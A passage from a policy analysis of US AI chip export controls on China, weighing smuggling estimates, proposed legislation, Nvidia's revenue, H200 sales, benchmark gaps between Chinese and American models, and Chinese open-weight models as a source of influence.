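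Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, describes smuggling on a scale that "significantly undermines" American policy.

If a third of China's compute is smuggled, smuggling has increased its stock by half. Those chips are only about 3% of the world's AI compute, but a share that small can matter. IFP projects that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 11 to 12 times as much if 4% of American chips leaked.

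A rough calculation suggests that the controls, despite heavy smuggling, still keep out most of the chips that China would otherwise have bought. Before the 2022 controls, China accounted for about 26% of Nvidia's revenue, according to IFP. The same share of Nvidia's 2025 output would have been about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks that smugglers brought in about 480,000 that year, roughly a fifth as many. Resale prices could run to 1.5 or 2 times what the manufacturer charged. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally legal until November 2026.

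### The gaps Feith wants to close

Feith supports six bills, each aimed at a different weakness. The AI Overwatch Act would write limits on chip exports into law and make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it approves sensitive licences. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in ways to detect smuggling. Two others deal with distillation and with Chinese tools in subsidised American factories.

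The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, which China still buys in large amounts from Japan, the Netherlands, and American companies that ship from plants abroad. Patel and colleagues found that allied governments often copy American restrictions six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese factories time to stockpile. ASML can still legally sell most Chinese buyers some older machines that can make 7nm chips. The act would press allies to match American rules and, if they refused, apply American law to foreign tools that rely on American technology. Like Turkel's wider foreign direct product rule, this would risk leading toolmakers to design American parts out of their machines.

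Feith also wanted a full account of the Blackwells that Chinese subsidiaries bought abroad before BIS's 31 May statement. He suspected a similar gap might let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung.

He said Washington had acknowledged for years, but never addressed, the gap left by remote access, the renting of chips in data centres outside China (even in Virginia). The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to such rentals, but the Commerce Department acted first. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

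The first reactions support Feith. Moonshot, the laboratory that makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. Sources told The Business Times that it expects to need a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. So a Chinese company with good engineers thinks it would release models about half as often without foreign chips, which also shows how much the earlier rules let through. But this is a company's forecast, relayed by unnamed people. American laboratories were also making distillation harder at the same time, so a slowdown in Chinese releases would be hard to attribute to chips alone. Ahmed (2026) names both pressures in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

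### What the controls cost American companies

Michael Sobolik has defended the controls in two replies to other commentators in the *Wall Street Journal*. In July 2025 Aaron Ginn argued that selling H20s would make Beijing rely on American technology. Sobolik replied in *Giving China Chips Derails Trump Decoupling* that American firms in telecommunications, self-driving cars, cranes and semiconductors have accused Chinese companies of stealing their technology. He wrote that those companies then sold it abroad below market price, and that the United States became dependent on China instead.

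His analogy is imperfect, because SMIC does not learn how to manufacture an H20 by owning one. But he was right to doubt that sales would create dependence. After Washington allowed H20 exports again, Beijing told Chinese companies in September 2025 to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

Sobolik also replied to Neil Chilson, who had opposed the AI Overwatch Act partly because he thought it would make American companies less competitive. In *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*, Sobolik wrote that export controls "don't seem to be materially harming Nvidia" and quoted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said in February 2026 that demand for computing was growing exponentially.

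Turkel had feared the opposite a year earlier, that strict controls would cut the revenue that pays for American research. So far, Sobolik has been right about revenue. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban of April 2025, but IFP projected about $155 billion of revenue from Nvidia's data-centre chips for the year to January 2026, and the company could sell whatever it made. IFP adds that an H20 uses some of the same scarce memory and packaging as a better chip, so in a shortage each sale to China can leave less for an American customer.

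Nvidia's sales figures are a weaker answer to ITIF's objection, because a company can have record revenue and still lose a market for good. ITIF argues that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, its Chinese rivals get the customers and the money. Programmers also leave CUDA, the software that runs Nvidia's chips, for Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and may not come back because switching is costly. Some of this has begun. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

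IFP replies that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. Extra customers may pay it more, but they can't increase its output while memory is the limit. Feith adds that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure of success, since selling chips to Chinese cloud and AI companies helps them compete with American ones worldwide. Both replies are persuasive for the next few years but weaker for the 2030s, when Huawei may have enough memory and much better software.

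### Whether compute decides the race

Feith puts compute first because it lets a laboratory train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He also cites leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have called the shortage of advanced chips their main constraint. ITIF disagrees, saying that China has a surplus of computing capacity and about a quarter of the world's total, against 44% for the United States. But those figures seem to cover data centres in general. Counting only AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

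Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published evidence that complicates Feith's argument. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

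China has enough hardware for a training run of that size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts that data centre alone at 81,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 does about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, so at 30% of full speed Horinger would need about seven weeks for the run. Getting Huawei's chips to work together for that long is harder. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

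The controls are therefore unlikely to stop China from training one very good model, but they can limit how many experiments its laboratories run and how many people can use the results. Researchers also find better algorithms through experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that distillation can make up some of the difference.

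## The case that blocking chips no longer settles the race

In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* (*The Washington Times*, 9 March 2026), Jason Hsu welcomed the decision to allow H200 sales. He argued that the competition has changed and that withholding a particular chip no longer decides who wins. He still accepts that Chinese chips lag behind the best American ones, and he denies that export controls have failed.

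### Training and deployment

Hsu uses "deployment" to mean the use of AI in factories, logistics networks, government agencies and military units, where he expects it to change economies and the balance of power. Training a leading model takes top-tier chips, but the trained model can run on weaker ones if there are plenty of them and they work together reliably. Hsu therefore calls chip denial "more like a speed bump than a roadblock". Denying China a chip like the H200 slows it for a while but does not stop it from building and using AI, and the effect fades as Chinese chips improve.

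He thinks other things now hold China back more: reliable electricity, data centres, cooling, networks, and organisations that know how to fit AI into their work. These take years and a lot of capital to develop, and no single chip can speed that up much.

The argument depends on chips being plentiful, which is its weak point. Huawei cannot make nearly enough of them, and DeepSeek had to limit access to V4 because it lacked hardware. A chip shortage hurts deployment as well as training, because every additional user needs more compute.

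Hsu gives no figures for China's power or data-centre constraints, and some Chinese commentators rank the problems differently. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, surveys what Chinese state media and policy writers said about the H200. Those in favour of buying it argued that China already had the ideas and the engineers and was deploying AI widely, but lacked compute. In March 2026 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, counted the scale of China's computing infrastructure and its skill at systems integration among the country's advantages, while Hsu lists much the same things as constraints. A party newspaper has an incentive to play up China's strengths, but the Chinese executives whom Feith cites also name chips as their main constraint.

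Hsu's argument is stronger for modest uses of AI. A factory that checks parts for defects may need only a small model, which runs well on an ordinary chip. His argument is also stronger over a long period, and much of his disagreement with Feith is about timing. Huawei's lag of several years is a serious handicap if AI transforms military power by 2030, but a minor one if countries take decades to absorb the technology. Hsu never says how long he expects them to take.

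### Why China took so few H200s

As of April 2026, four months after President Trump announced the sales, no H200s had reached China. Hsu's explanation, offered in March, is that Chinese companies prefer a weaker chip they can count on getting, because repeated rounds of controls have taught them that Washington can cut off their supply without notice. In his Senate testimony, Feith allowed for other reasons: Beijing might be pressing companies to buy from Huawei, hoping for permission to buy something better, or getting chips by other routes. Chinese demand for American chips is fading if Hsu is right, but the low sales are poor evidence of that if Feith's reasons explain them.

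The Chinese commentary gives some support to both. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not repair the damage that erratic American policy had done to trust. The H20 ban was a recent example of that policy, and it caught Chinese companies that had built systems around the chip unprepared. But state media also argued that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they needed them, and that programmers who used its CUDA software would find it hard to switch. These are reasons for a government to protect an industry, which fits Feith's first explanation. Wang and Delach report little evidence that Beijing was holding out for a better chip.

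State newspapers indicate what Beijing wants, but Alibaba may want something different. Wang and Delach note that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, both hoped to buy H200s. Hsu conflates the government's view with the companies' when he attributes Beijing's lack of enthusiasm to what Chinese companies have learned. Washington also caused some of the delay. In early February the State Department was holding up licences and pressing for tighter terms, although Beijing had already cleared Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 chips.

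H200 sales since April have been small. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Beijing was approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

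In November Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans to send more. She did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If the $2.4 billion covered all of those chips, each would have sold for at most $4,000, far below any plausible price, so either Nvidia has not yet recorded most of them as sales or the Hong Kong estimate is too high.

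On this evidence, pressure from Beijing explains more than the companies' own caution does. Chips would not pile up in Hong Kong if nobody on the mainland wanted them. The rule that companies keep most of their H200s abroad is also evidence of that pressure. Washington can cut off a chip in a Malaysian data centre more easily than one in Shanghai, so a government worried mainly about being cut off would want the chips at home. The rule makes more sense as a way to reserve the mainland market for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Hsu is still right about part of the motive, because one reason Beijing wants its own chip industry is to escape American controls.

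Feith's "other routes" matter too. Even if each of the ten Chinese buyers Washington approved had received 10,000 H200s, the total would be about a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad, but it does not describe the signs.

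### What Hsu would control instead

Hsu wants to keep export controls but aim them at advanced training systems, very large computing clusters, and sensitive military, surveillance and intelligence uses. Washington would pay less attention to the specifications of each chip and more to how much computing power a buyer assembles and for what purpose.

By a rough calculation, the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received, running at 30% of full speed, would need about 13 months for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. At the same 30%, 100,000 H200s would need less than six weeks. A rule based only on chip specifications doesn't account for quantity, which can determine whether a chip is a minor or a major concern.

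A limit on Chinese clusters would be hard to enforce. American officials cannot inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia whenever they like, and a company that buys H200s to run a chatbot can later connect them for training. Washington still has the most control when the chips are sold, so a limit on clusters would probably become a limit on how many chips each buyer may have. Applying his own test, Hsu might then refuse large H200 orders, even though he welcomed the end of the ban.

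His approach suits data centres outside China better, because their owners need American chips and have reason to cooperate. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access is close to what he had in mind, because it depends on how much computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies.

### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, though the number depends on the test. If chips decided everything, the gap would be years. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed on this index by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

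The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a similar gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, putting it about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). It tested models on nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results using a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This allows comparison between models that did not all take the same tests. On this scale, the odds that GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, would solve a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

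In DeepSeek's own evaluation, V4 had matched American models that were only two months old. The two evaluations differ mainly in their choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or accidentally train it on the answers, so the unpublished test is probably more reliable.

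The next Chinese models were closer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber security, it matched a model four months older. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind in cyber security, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

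Moonshot's Kimi K3 got a much bigger reaction when it came out on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). That ranking comes from Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that K3 came third, slightly behind the same two models, on Artificial Analysis's broader index of nine benchmarks. Neither ranking included Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available.

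The British and American institutes then tested K3's ability to carry out cyber attacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a much wider gap. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes also gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never used one to take full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The results are preliminary and cover only one field, but they show why "erased" was too strong. A model can build a web page that people like and still fail at a long task in which each step depends on the last.

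EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, scores about 46 or 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models. A gap in index points does not convert directly into a lag in months.

A gap of roughly four to eight months is small compared with China's deficit in chips, which supports Hsu's view that withholding chips does not determine how good Chinese models are. But the gap doesn't show that those models would be as good as they are now without American chips and distillation.

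### Free models as a source of influence

Hsu pointed out in March that chip controls do nothing about another source of Chinese influence, the open-weight models that anyone can download and run. That summer he wrote in *The New York Times* (*China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*) that China had spent three years giving away its most capable AI and that this generosity "was always temporary". Chinese officials had reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to some advanced models. Hsu expected Washington to turn to a ban of its own, which he thought would be a mistake. He wanted America and its allies to release open-weight models on a dependable schedule instead, so that anyone who built on one could count on a successor.

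Beijing has since moved partly in the direction he predicted. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

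But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Moonshot published the parameters of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the proposal. So Beijing is giving itself the means to hold back future models, but it has not ended the free releases. It also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Foreign users still risk losing access to the next version, and Hsu wants American developers to remove that risk.

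Many of those users are American. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that replacing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Their proposal is closer to Hsu's position than to the general ban he feared, since he had called in March for standards on the use of foreign models in sensitive settings.

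His remedy has its own drawbacks. A Chinese company could download an American open-weight model as easily as anyone else, and would benefit from the American chips that trained it. Release is also irreversible. AISI warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse, and users who run a model on their own machines can strip out its safeguards. Both problems become more serious as American open models get closer to the frontier.

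John Lee, another senior fellow at Hudson, argues in *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia* (April 2026) that American companies offer the best technology, while Chinese ones offer something "good enough" that is cheaper and available at once. The Chinese companies also provide loans, training and data centres, and work closely with local firms. Alibaba Cloud, for example, sells its services through the Indonesian company Indonet, which also builds them into its own products. Lee expects the main contest over adoption to be in Thailand, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia and Brunei, which are wary of depending on either power but afraid of missing out on AI.

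Google, which competes with Chinese companies for cloud and AI customers, sponsored the research, as the memo states on its first page. Lee's evidence on strategy is also better than his evidence on results. His investment figures cover 2010 to 2021, when American investors made 185 AI deals in the region worth $2.1 billion and Chinese investors made 50 worth $2.5 billion. He does not measure how many people or companies in the region use Chinese models.

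Hsu's case against relying on chip controls is strongest on adoption abroad. A Chinese company needs its own chips to serve customers from its own data centres, but whoever downloads an open-weight model supplies the hardware to run it. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ran the model on Nvidia H200s and B200s.
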